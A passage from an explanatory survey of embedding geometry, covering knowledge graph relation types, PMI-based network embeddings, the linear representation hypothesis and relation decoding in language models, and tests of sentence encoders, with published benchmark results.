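*Interpreting Knowledge Graph Relation Representation from Word Embeddings* (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019) tries to derive the right transformation from the geometry of PMI vectors. It sorts relations into three classes based on which parts of the two words' PMI vectors agree.

In a **relatedness** relation, such as the "see also" link between "clean" and "tidy", the two words have similar PMI values with some set of context words, and their other values can be anything. "Milk" and "cheese" have similar values for words about dairy and breakfast. In the toy table, "king" and "queen" agree on "crown" and "bread" but not on the pronouns. To detect this relation, a model has to compare only the entries that matter, so it needs a projection **P** to discard the rest, which addition can't do. If the model compares the projected vectors with a dot product,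 the score is **s**ᵀ**P**ᵀ**Po**, and the matrix **P**ᵀ**P** is always symmetric.

In a **specialisation**, one word has the contexts of the other and some more of its own, as "Yellowstone River" has those of "river". In a **context shift**, each word has contexts that the other lacks, as with "aircraft" and its part "cabin". Both classes need a projection to check what the words share and an offset for what changes:

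$$-\lVert\mathbf{P}\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{P}\mathbf{o}\rVert^2$$

The change can differ between pairs. If a relation adds the contexts of any city, for instance, the offset can represent only what all the cities have in common, and the projection has to remove the rest.

Relatedness is a special case of specialisation, which is a special case of context shift. Allen and colleagues conjecture that these types cover every semantic relation, because each feature of a word must stay the same, change or be irrelevant. They predict relatedness relations are the easiest to learn and context shifts the hardest. They expect DistMult to suit relatedness, TransE to do poorly on nearly everything, and MuRE to do best overall.

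MuRE doesn't quite match the formula, because it transforms only the subject. Its biases, b_s and b_o, can make up for this. Multiplying out the square gives 2(**Rs** + **r**)·**o** − ‖**o**‖² + b_o, apart from terms that don't involve the object. If b_o cancels ‖**o**‖², any dimension in which **Rs** + **r** is zero no longer affects which object ranks highest. *Multi-relational Poincaré Graph Embeddings* (2019), which introduced MuRE, tested changes to its transformations and biases and reports that each one lowered performance.

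### Results for each relation

Allen and colleagues tested the predictions on WN18RR, a graph of 40,943 entities from WordNet, and NELL-995, a graph of 75,492 entities such as athletes, chemicals and places. They also included a version of MuRE without the rescaling, as a fairer stand-in for TransE. The table gives Hits@10 on WN18RR.

| Relation and example | Class | TransE | MuRE, offset only | DistMult | TuckER | MuRE |
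|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb group (hatch, incubate) | Relatedness | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Derived form (question, inquire) | Relatedness | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| See also (clean, tidy) | Relatedness | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Instance of (Yellowstone River, river) | Specialisation | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Kind of (land reform, reform) | Specialisation | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
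| Topic (quark, physics) | Context shift | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Usage (colloquialism, figure) | Context shift | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Region (Rome, gladiator) | Context shift | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Has member (genus Carya, pecan tree) | Context shift | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Has part (aircraft, cabin) | Context shift | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
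| All | | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

MuRE was best or tied for best on all ten relations, as predicted. Relatedness relations were also clearly the easiest. But "kind of", a specialisation, had the lowest score, even though it made up 40% of the facts. Allen and colleagues attribute the low score to its long chains of categories, which none of these models handle well.

On NELL-995, they scored 12 randomly chosen relations. TransE came last on every one, so the table omits it.

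| Relation | Class | MuRE, offset only | DistMult | TuckER | MuRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team plays against team | Relatedness | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clothing goes with clothing | Relatedness | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Agent collaborates with agent | Relatedness | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Type of profession | Specialisation | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Type of animal | Specialisation | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
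| Type of chemical | Specialisation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Athlete plays sport | Context shift | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Item found in room | Context shift | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Body part contains body part | Context shift | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| At date | Context shift | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Location within location | Context shift | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
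| At location | Context shift | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All 200 relations | | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Here DistMult performed best on all three relatedness relations, and MuRE was best or tied for best on seven of the other nine. On average, the classes also followed the predicted order. Overall, though, MuRE only tied with TuckER, perhaps because sharing tables between relations helps TuckER when there are 200 relations.

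The prediction about offsets held up less well. On WN18RR, MuRE without the rescaling beat DistMult overall, and its lead over TransE (0.52 to 0.38) was larger than full MuRE's lead over this reduced version. The reduced version represents relations just as TransE does, so its lead over TransE must come from its biases or its training. Offset models aren't purely additive either, since expanding −‖**s** + **r** − **o**‖² gives the product 2**s**·**o**, but this product doesn't change with the relation.

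In a second test, each model classified facts as true or false instead of ranking candidates. MuRE accepted 50% of the true test facts in WN18RR, the offset-only version 47%, and DistMult and TuckER 37% each. For "has part", the two models without offsets accepted only 5% and 9%, compared with 22% for MuRE and 24% for the offset-only version. This supports the claim that such relations need an offset. However, the offset-only version also accepted more facts that the graph did not contain, 5.9 per question compared with 2.1 for MuRE. In a small sample of these, Allen and colleagues judged about 31% of the offset-only version's facts to be correct, compared with 73% of MuRE's.

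### Is the structure shared with text?

The derivation relies on the hypothesis that vectors from knowledge graph models have the same structure as vectors trained on text. This does not follow from the earlier results, because word2vec's training leads to PMI, while knowledge graph models learn from labelled facts and are not given co-occurrence counts. Allen says in his thesis that he does not expect them to learn PMI. He claims that PMI vectors reveal a structure that a suitable model could learn, because the features that determine which words occur together also determine which facts are true.

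The experiments fit the hypothesis, but much of the evidence has a simpler explanation. Relatedness relations may be easy to predict because many of them hold in both directions. If "question" is a derived form of "inquire", the reverse is also true, and the training data may well contain it. Allen and colleagues left one WordNet relation out of the tests partly for this reason. They also report how one-way each relation is, from 0, when every chain of links can be followed back, to 1, when none can. Across the six relatedness relations, this figure rises from 0 for verb groups to 0.51 for collaborators, and MuRE's score falls in the same order, from 0.97 to 0.58.

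The same applies to the transformations themselves. As predicted, TuckER's tables were much more symmetric for relatedness relations (0.50 to 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1) than for the others (0.04 to 0.13). MuRE's offsets were also shorter, at 0.69 to 0.97 against 1.03 to 2.11. But any relation that holds in both directions should produce this. If **s** + **r** = **o** and **o** + **r** = **s**, then **r** must be zero, whatever the entities' vectors have to do with text. (TransE's offsets fit less well. Its offset for "has member" was shorter than those for two relatedness relations, though TransE hardly learned "has member" at all.)

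MuRE's success isn't fully independent evidence either, because the same researchers designed it while developing the theory. They also assigned relations to classes by hand, and left out a popular Freebase dataset because nearly all its relations were context shifts.

Yang and colleagues started a variant of DistMult from vectors that word2vec had learned for whole entity names, and Hits@10 on Freebase rose from 63.3% to 73.2%. It fell to 52.5% when they started from the average of the vectors for the separate words in each name. They suspect that averaging works badly for the names of people, places, organisations and films, which made up more than 73% of the entities. Text-trained vectors therefore contain information that helps to predict facts, but they may not share a geometry with vectors trained on the graph, since training could have rearranged them.

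### Do similar entities get nearby vectors?

Recommender systems and searches for new uses of drugs often assume that entities with nearby embeddings are similar. Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?*, counting two entities as similar if the graph contains similar facts about them. Suppose Bob and Julie both play the guitar but live in different cities and have different friends. They share one of five distinct facts, so their similarity is 0.2. If the comparison extends one step further through the graph, it also includes that both live in the same German region and have a friend at Vodafone, which raises their similarity to 0.5.

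For each entity, Hubert and colleagues compared the most similar entities by this measure with the nearest ones by cosine. Agreement between the two lists was limited and varied a good deal between kinds of entity, even within one model. In most cases, models that predicted facts better did not match the graph's similarities better.

One likely reason is that a relation's score can depend on only a few of the numbers in an entity vector, while cosine uses all of them. Arbitrary stretching is again a problem. If we double the first number in every DistMult entity vector and divide the first number in every relation vector by four, all the scores stay the same but the cosines change.

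### Walks through a network

The link to word2vec is much firmer for networks with unlabelled connections, such as friendships. DeepWalk starts at a node, moves repeatedly to a random neighbour, and treats the list of visited nodes as a sentence. Word2vec then learns a vector for each node from many such walks. Because the training is the same, Levy and Goldberg's result also applies here, and the network determines the PMI table.

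Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, worked out this table. Let p_r(j|i) be the probability that a walk from node *i* is at node *j* after *r* steps, and let q_j be node *j*'s share of all link ends. With a window of *T* steps and *k* random pairs for each real one, the ideal dot product is

$$\log\frac{\frac1T\sum_{r=1}^{T}p_r(j\mid i)}{q_j}-\log k$$

The fraction compares how often walks from *i* reach *j* with how often they would by chance. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another, and D is linked only to C. A walk from A can't reach D in one step and is there after two with probability 1/6, so the average over a window of two is 1/12. D has one of the eight link ends, so the chance probability is 1/8 and the PMI is log(2/3), or −0.41. With a window of one, A and D would never co-occur, and their PMI would be minus infinity.

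The formula assumes very long walks on a connected network with two-way links, whose nodes can't be divided into two groups so that every link runs between the groups. It also assumes vectors with enough dimensions to fit every entry in the table. LINE is the special case with a window of one. In node2vec, each step depends on the previous node as well as the current one, so its table has a similar form but requires probabilities for sequences of three nodes. Qiu and colleagues also computed an approximation of DeepWalk's table directly and compressed it. The resulting vectors did up to 50% better than those of DeepWalk and LINE on standard network tasks.

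Two nodes have nearby vectors when walks from them tend to visit the same other nodes, whether or not the two are linked. In a social network, two people with nearby vectors usually belong to the same circle. The links have no labels, so the vectors can't show how the two people are related. Rivals with the same acquaintances may have vectors as close together as those of friends.

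## Word relations inside language models

A large language model has three kinds of vectors. Each token in its vocabulary has an input vector, which the model looks up whenever the token occurs in a text. The model's layers turn each input vector into a series of hidden states, which also take in information from the earlier tokens. Each token also has an output vector, which the model uses to score that token as a possible next token. In "Long live the", the input vector for "the" is the same as in any other text, but its last hidden state depends on the whole phrase, and the model uses that state to predict a word such as "king".

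Writing **h**(x) for the last hidden state of a text x and **u**(y) for the output vector of a token y, the probability that y comes next is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{u}(y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. As in word2vec, training fits a dot product to the logarithm of a probability. Comparing two tokens removes Z:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}{p(\text{king}\mid x)}=\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\bigl(\mathbf{u}(\text{queen})-\mathbf{u}(\text{king})\bigr)$$

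If the offset from "king" to "queen" equals the one from "man" to "woman", the odds of "queen" against "king" must equal the odds of "woman" against "man" after every text. This is the earlier condition on probability ratios, with a whole text in place of a single context word, and it is harder to satisfy. For example, after "The bishop captured the", "queen" is far more likely than "king", but "woman" is not far more likely than "man".

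The theories based on word counts are harder to apply to language models. Most long texts occur only once, so a table counting how often each token follows each text is almost empty. Word2vec can adjust each word's vector separately, while a language model has to compute the vectors for all texts with the same layers, and the formula above covers only the last layer.

Hidden states also vary with context in ways that no fixed vector can describe. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) measured, in Ministral3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, how context moves words away from their positions in a neutral context. The shifts differed in size and direction from word to word, and no single direction dominated.

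### Directions for concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts, such as gender or language, as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it:

- Word pairs that differ only in the concept have offsets that point the same way.
- A weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state predicts the concept.
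- Adding a certain vector to a hidden state changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

The theory starts from pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender, or "king" and "roi" for language. It covers concepts with two values and assumes that a word's value can be read from the word itself. A concept has the direction **g** if the offset of every pair that differs only in that concept is a positive multiple of **g**. The multiples can differ, so "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" only have to form a trapezium, whose parallel sides can have different lengths.

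The second version follows because, if the offset from "king" to "queen" is α**g**, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are α **h**·**g**, a weighted sum of the numbers in **h**.

The third version requires a direction among the hidden states, which Park and colleagues define through pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding this direction to a hidden state should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "king" relative to "roi". Its dot product must therefore be positive with the gender direction and zero with the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender.

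### Which angles mean something

Training doesn't determine the angle between the vectors for two concepts, just as it doesn't determine cosines in word2vec. Stretching all the output vectors along one direction, and shrinking the hidden states along it to compensate, changes the angles but not the predictions.

Park and colleagues choose the angles by a rule: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be at right angles. Gender and English-to-French qualify. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because one word can't be in French and Russian at once. Their measure for comparing two directions **a** and **b**, which they call the causal inner product, is

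$$\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}\rangle=\mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{u})^{-1}\,\mathbf{b}$$

Cov(**u**) measures how the numbers in the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary, so this amounts to whitening the output vectors first. It also converts a concept's direction among output vectors into its direction among hidden states.

The derivation assumes that a suitable measure exists and that freely varying concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, counting each word once. It also assumes as many mutually independent concepts as dimensions, or 4,096 in the tested model. These assumptions still leave one number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing them.

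They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each concept, they compared each word pair's offset with the average offset of the other pairs. The offsets agreed better than those of random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, which was also among the hardest relations for knowledge graph models.

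Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports such right angles almost everywhere, including where they should not appear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adds that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts cannot vary freely.

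Among the exceptions, concepts that involve verbs overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar rules for capital letters.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extend the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They test it on more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. However, the objection to right angles applies here too.

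To test the third version, they added the gender direction to the last hidden state of "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" at low strength and to "queen" at higher strengths. Adding the same direction in other texts changed the odds between "king" and "queen" but not the odds between "king" and "King".

However, this test reveals little about how the model works. After the last hidden state, the model only takes dot products with the output vectors, so adding a fixed vector to that state changes the log odds by the same amount after every text. One could calculate that amount from the output vectors without running the model. The result confirms that the output vectors are usefully arranged, but it doesn't show that earlier layers use the gender direction.

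### Why next-token training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why concepts should have directions. In the paper's model of language, each token stands for a different combination of yes/no concepts. A text settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not its gender. The probability of each gender then depends only on the concepts that the text has settled.

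The first reason is matching odds. If the odds between male and female are the same after every text that leaves gender open, then every gender offset has the same dot product with the hidden states of those texts. The offsets must therefore agree in all the directions that those hidden states cover. Independent concepts meet this condition, much as independent attributes produce matching ratios in Korchinski and colleagues' theory. Jiang and colleagues concede that the condition is too strict for real language.

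Their second reason doesn't require matching odds. If a text requires the next word to be female, the probability of "king" should be zero. No finite dot product can achieve this, so training keeps lengthening the offset from "king" to "queen". Earlier work had shown that in such cases gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps, settles on the direction that separates texts requiring a male word from texts requiring a female one by the widest margin. The offset of every word pair that differs in gender has to separate the same two kinds of text, so all the offsets end up pointing the same way.

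The proof covers only the part of training that involves texts that determine a single concept. It uses a simplified loss, lets every vector vary freely instead of computing it from the text, and assumes that training continues forever. One version holds the hidden states fixed, while the other trains both sets of vectors but requires the offsets and hidden states to start at right angles to one another and with equal lengths.

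Simulations suggest that the result does not strictly depend on these assumptions. Jiang and colleagues trained models on three to seven concepts that depended on one another in random ways. The offsets for each concept had average cosines of at least 0.97, both among output vectors and among hidden states. Directions also appeared when some combinations of concepts were missing, or when the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were concepts.

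A test on LLaMA-2 used the average difference between hidden states for passages in two languages. The French–Spanish difference matched the directions from word pairs for French–Spanish and similar concepts better than those for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

In real language, synonyms can share all their concepts, and few texts make a word strictly impossible, so it is unclear how much of the alignment in large models comes from the second mechanism. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also assumes hidden concepts but reaches a more general result. Under its assumptions, a model's representations approximate a linear transformation of the probabilities of those concepts given the text.

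### When the geometry is unique

Two models can make identical predictions with different vectors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out how different the vectors can be. If the models agree on every probability, they also agree on the log odds between any two tokens *a* and *b*:

$$\mathbf{h}'(x)\cdot\bigl(\mathbf{u}'(a)-\mathbf{u}'(b)\bigr)=\mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\bigl(\mathbf{u}(a)-\mathbf{u}(b)\bigr)$$

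With *d* dimensions, we can write this equation for *d* pairs of tokens. If none of the *d* offsets is a linear combination of the others in either model, the equations have a single solution, **h**′(x) = **Ah**(x), where the matrix **A** is the same for every text. The two models' hidden states then differ only by a linear transformation. A similar argument applies to the output vectors. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement on the offsets the diversity condition and consider it mild for neural networks. Their result covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT.

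If a linear transformation maps one model's vectors to another's, both models have the same parallelograms, because the transformation keeps equal offsets equal and parallel offsets parallel. But it can change angles and lengths, so their cosines may differ. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If every linear transformation counts as a change of coordinates, it makes sense to claim that two offsets are parallel, but not that two concepts are at right angles.

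In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Then only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions have to match. For example, suppose a model has three dimensions but all the offsets between its output vectors lie in a plane. The part of a hidden state at right angles to that plane has no effect on the probabilities, so it can take any value. So four hidden states that form a parallelogram in one model may not form one in another.

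Marconato and colleagues also prove that two output offsets are parallel, within the part that affects predictions, exactly when the log odds of the two pairs are proportional across all texts. This holds for any strings, including meaningless ones, so it doesn't explain why related words would have parallel offsets.

In practice, separately trained models never agree exactly, but Roeder and colleagues found that the models' hidden states came closer to a linear match with more data and larger networks. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel offsets in plots of the directions along which vectors vary most, although the theorem allows large distortions there. Something else, perhaps the architecture or the training method, must be keeping those distortions small.

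### Analogies on hidden states

None of these theorems covers the middle layers, where directions tend to be clearest. The survey describes experiments on a 28-layer model in which predicting and changing concepts worked best at layer 15, and it lists explaining this result as an open problem.

Plain cosine similarity is unreliable for hidden states. Ethayarajh found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 are unevenly spread, much like word2vec's vectors. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes the part that all hidden states share, but the resulting offset still reflects differences in the words' spelling, grammar and position.

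Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested whether removing such information makes analogies work better in Llama-2-7b. They used the model's attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the current hidden state. A table of numbers in each head determines what it copies. Earlier work had found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues added the tables of the top 80 meaning heads into one linear transformation, and did the same for the token heads.

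They placed each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the hidden state of the word's last token. They then checked whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to "Beijing". Accuracy was 47% with raw hidden states and 80% after the transformation from the meaning heads. For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when prompted with five examples.

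The candidates were only the words in each task, which makes the test much easier than searching a whole vocabulary. But the words in the question also counted as candidates, and under that rule word2vec almost always fails by returning one of them. Some errors here were of that kind, especially for present participles such as "looking".

The transformation from the token heads worked better for analogies that change a word's spelling, such as "code is to coding as dance is to dancing". Plural nouns worked with both transformations, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the one from the token heads, perhaps because the verb ending has more to do with agreement than with meaning. Neither transformation did better than the sum of all the heads for comparatives, superlatives or turning adjectives into adverbs.

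Feucht and colleagues then kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 patterns in each transformation, and accuracy did not fall. The information needed for these analogies therefore occupies a small part of the hidden state, which may explain why raw hidden states do so much worse.

### Relations that cannot form parallelograms

No linear transformation can make "opposite" a constant offset. As with synonyms, swapping the two words reverses the offset, and the two offsets are still the reverse of each other after a linear transformation.

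Feucht and colleagues give this as the reason to expect poor results on their "opposite" task. But the argument applies only when the word pairs run both ways, and adding "un-" to an adjective always goes one way. Park and colleagues found a common vector direction for this change. If the pairs in the "opposite" task all run from the plain word to the negative one, like "likely" and "unlikely", the low accuracy on that task needs another explanation.

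Many-to-one relations pose the same problem inside language models as in word vectors. "Remember" and "river" could share an offset to their first letter, "R", only if their vectors were identical. A transformation could erase the differences between them, but one used for many relations has to keep the two words distinct, so each relation would need its own transformation.

### Decoding a relation without a constant offset

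Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, gave each relation its own transformation. For "Miles Davis plays the", they took the hidden state **s** of "Miles Davis" from a middle layer. They then approximated the last hidden state **o**, from which the model predicts "trumpet", as

$$\mathbf{o}\approx\mathbf{W}\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

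They estimated **W** by measuring how small changes in **s** affect **o** inside the model and averaging the results over eight examples, rather than by fitting **W** to the answers. They then scaled **W** up by a constant because it underestimated the changes. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) explains that this method only requires the model's computation to be smooth. The resulting **W** and **b** are evidence of a linear relation if they also work for new subjects.

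Hernandez and colleagues tested a linear formula for each of 47 relations in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that the model got right. For almost half of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model for more than 60% of new subjects. It failed for others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. The model must retrieve those facts in a way that no single linear formula captures.

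Replacing **Ws** + **b** with a constant offset, **s** + **b**, worked much worse. So a relation that a linear formula can decode isn't necessarily an offset. As in knowledge graph models, the table **W** can discard differences between subjects, which an offset cannot do. The formula also did badly when applied to the subject's input vector. The early layers apparently have to add facts about Miles Davis before later layers can use them.

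Word statistics may partly determine which relations are linear. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that these formulas tend to work when the subject and object often appear together in the training text, and to fail when they rarely do. The finding would explain the contrast between capitals and chief executives, but so far it is only a correlation.

Success also depends on how researchers define a concept. The survey describes a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A weighted sum of its hidden state identified black and white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

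### Whether models use relation vectors

Information that researchers can decode from a model's vectors may play no part in its predictions. Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for the months form a ring, for example, but the model adds months as ordinary numbers. To find out whether a model uses a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see what happens to the output.

Hernandez and colleagues did this by inverting their formula. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they calculated which change in **s** should turn the final state for "trumpet" into the one for "guitar", then made that change in the middle layer. They found that such edits could control the model's answers. Editing a middle layer gives stronger evidence than editing the last hidden state, because the remaining layers still process the edited vector. But the result supports the use of a linear formula, not of a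 constant offset.

The most direct evidence for offsets comes from an earlier experiment on GPT-2 Medium. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, compared the hidden state in each layer with the output vectors to see which token the model would predict at that point. When the model had to name the capital of Poland, the leading token was first "Poland", then abruptly became "Warsaw" about two thirds of the way through the layers. A feed-forward network caused the change. Each layer contains one, which processes each token's hidden state separately and adds a vector to it.

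Merullo and colleagues saved the vectors added in this one example and inserted them into layers 18 to 23 while the model processed text that contained no hint about capitals. The text repeated "table mug free China" so that the model would predict "China" next. If the saved vectors represent the relation, they should change that prediction to "Beijing". The table shows, for each relation, how often the right answer came first and how often the vectors had no real effect.

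| Relation | Right answer first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

These success rates are modest, but the vectors came from a single example and usually moved the right answer up the list. For countries, the average rank of the capital rose from about 10th to 3rd. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, which also suit offsets between word vectors. Removing some of the feed-forward networks did much less harm when the answer was already in the prompt, which suggests that these networks recall facts from training.

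These results are consistent with the poor performance of offsets in Hernandez and colleagues' test, where a single offset had to replace all the computation between the subject's middle hidden state and the final prediction. GPT-2 applies the offset after its earlier layers have made "Poland" the leading prediction, so the offset only has to change one word to another.

It is less clear how far this mechanism extends to larger models. In GPT-J, the inserted vectors still strongly affected upper case, but had smaller effects on capital cities and past tenses. For the largest models in the survey, the evidence mostly concerns single concepts. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write more about the bridge. In 2025, Nguyen and Leng reported directions for truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models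 with up to 70 billion parameters. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, by contrast, Lei and Cooper found that the chemical elements lie along a spiral, so no constant offset could lead from each element to the next.

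## Sentence encoders, image models and other networks

Word2vec learns by distinguishing real pairs of words from random ones. Many newer networks learn the same way from pairs of larger items, such as a picture and its caption, two altered copies of one photograph, or two sentences with the same meaning. In this method, called contrastive learning, an encoder network turns each item into a vector and is trained to score real pairs higher than random ones. The ideal scores are again PMI values.

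### PMI between paired items

Suppose a model gets a picture *x* and *N* captions, one of which belongs to the picture while the rest come from random pictures. It computes a score f(x,c) for each caption, usually the cosine of the two vectors divided by a small number called the temperature. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{f(x,c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(x,c_j)}}$$

Training raises the probability of the right caption. The usual loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), and it is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. To find those, suppose that caption *i* is the real partner. It then comes from p(c|x) and the others from p(c), so the chance of seeing this list of captions is

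$$p(c_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}p(c_j)=\frac{p(c_i\mid x)}{p(c_i)}\prod_{j}p(c_j)$$

The last product is the same whichever caption is right, so it cancels. The true probability of caption *i* is its ratio p(c_i|x)/p(c_i) divided by the sum of all *N* ratios, and the model matches this when

$$f(x,c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}+a(x)=\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)+a(x)$$

Here a(x) can be any number that is the same for all captions. Word2vec's yes-or-no question fixes it at −log *k*, but InfoNCE doesn't determine it, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the choice. Many models also train in the other direction, choosing among pictures for a given caption, and then the number has to be the same for all pairs.

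Suppose a caption about a dog on a beach makes up 2% of the captions that fit a certain photograph and 0.01% of all captions. Its PMI with the photograph is log 200, or 5.3. A caption that fits every picture equally well has a PMI of 0. With a temperature of 0.1, the photograph's cosines with the two captions should differ by 0.53. As with word2vec, vectors of a few hundred numbers can only approximate these scores.

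When both items are altered copies of one photograph, a single encoder usually handles both. Sharing an encoder would be a problem for the words "Hong" and "Kong", because each seldom occurs near itself. Image copies avoid this problem if the program makes the two independently, because any copy then pairs with itself at least as often as chance predicts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that one set of vectors can then reproduce PMI exactly, apart from a constant, if the world is smooth enough.

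An encoder trained on pairs gives two items nearby vectors if they are likely to form a pair, so what nearness means depends on how the pairs were chosen. If the pairs are altered copies of an image that differ in colour, recording colour does little to help the encoder match them. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that an encoder trained on paraphrases won't necessarily place a question near its answer. An encoder trained on questions and answers should, even though the two texts are related rather than similar.

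### Paraphrase between sentences

A sentence encoder, unlike a sum of word vectors, takes word order into account, so it could tell "the snake bites the tiger" from "the tiger bites the snake". *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested whether encoders do this. It used a program that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and turns the graph back into a sentence. An encoder failed if it placed the original at least as close to the altered sentence as to a paraphrase.

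*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kinds of change to English sentences but tests encoders with translations. The encoder had to place a sentence in another language closer to its English original than to the altered English version. The table shows how often encoders failed. The second column is the average for 17 encoders on a test set of 200 languages.

| Change | Against a paraphrase (29 encoders) | Against a translation (17 encoders) |
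|---|---|---|
| Negation added | 29% | 16% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 31% | 20% |
| Roles swapped | 21% | 21% |
| Word replaced by a broader one | 9% | 21% |
| Detail removed | 10% | not tested |

Negation was among the hardest changes in the first test and the easiest in the second. One likely reason is that a negated sentence shares nearly all its words with the original, while a true paraphrase may share few, so an encoder that relies on shared words will wrongly choose the negated sentence. The second test avoids this problem because it uses a sentence in another language, which shares few words with either English version. The tests also used different encoders, and Li and colleagues kept only altered sentences that clearly contradicted the original.

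The results for LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, support this explanation. On paraphrases that shared most of their words with the original, LaBSE had the best combined score of all 29 encoders, 0.97 out of 1. On more freely worded paraphrases, its score fell to 0.54, while the best encoder scored 0.80. But it came second in the test with translations, the kind of pair it was trained on.

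Random choice would fail half the time in the second test. Swapping roles occasionally produced odd sentences. For example, a team looking for an effect of tidal forces became a tide that looks at effects. An encoder could reject such a sentence without distinguishing who did what, so the role swap may look slightly easier than it is.

Within a family, larger encoders tend to do better. The Qwen3 encoders averaged 69% correct with 0.6 billion parameters and 80% with 8 billion, but LaBSE reached 88% with roughly a tenth as many parameters as the larger Qwen3 encoder. The choice of training pairs seems to matter at least as much as size. Text length also matters. In one test set, accuracy was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

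### Arithmetic with images

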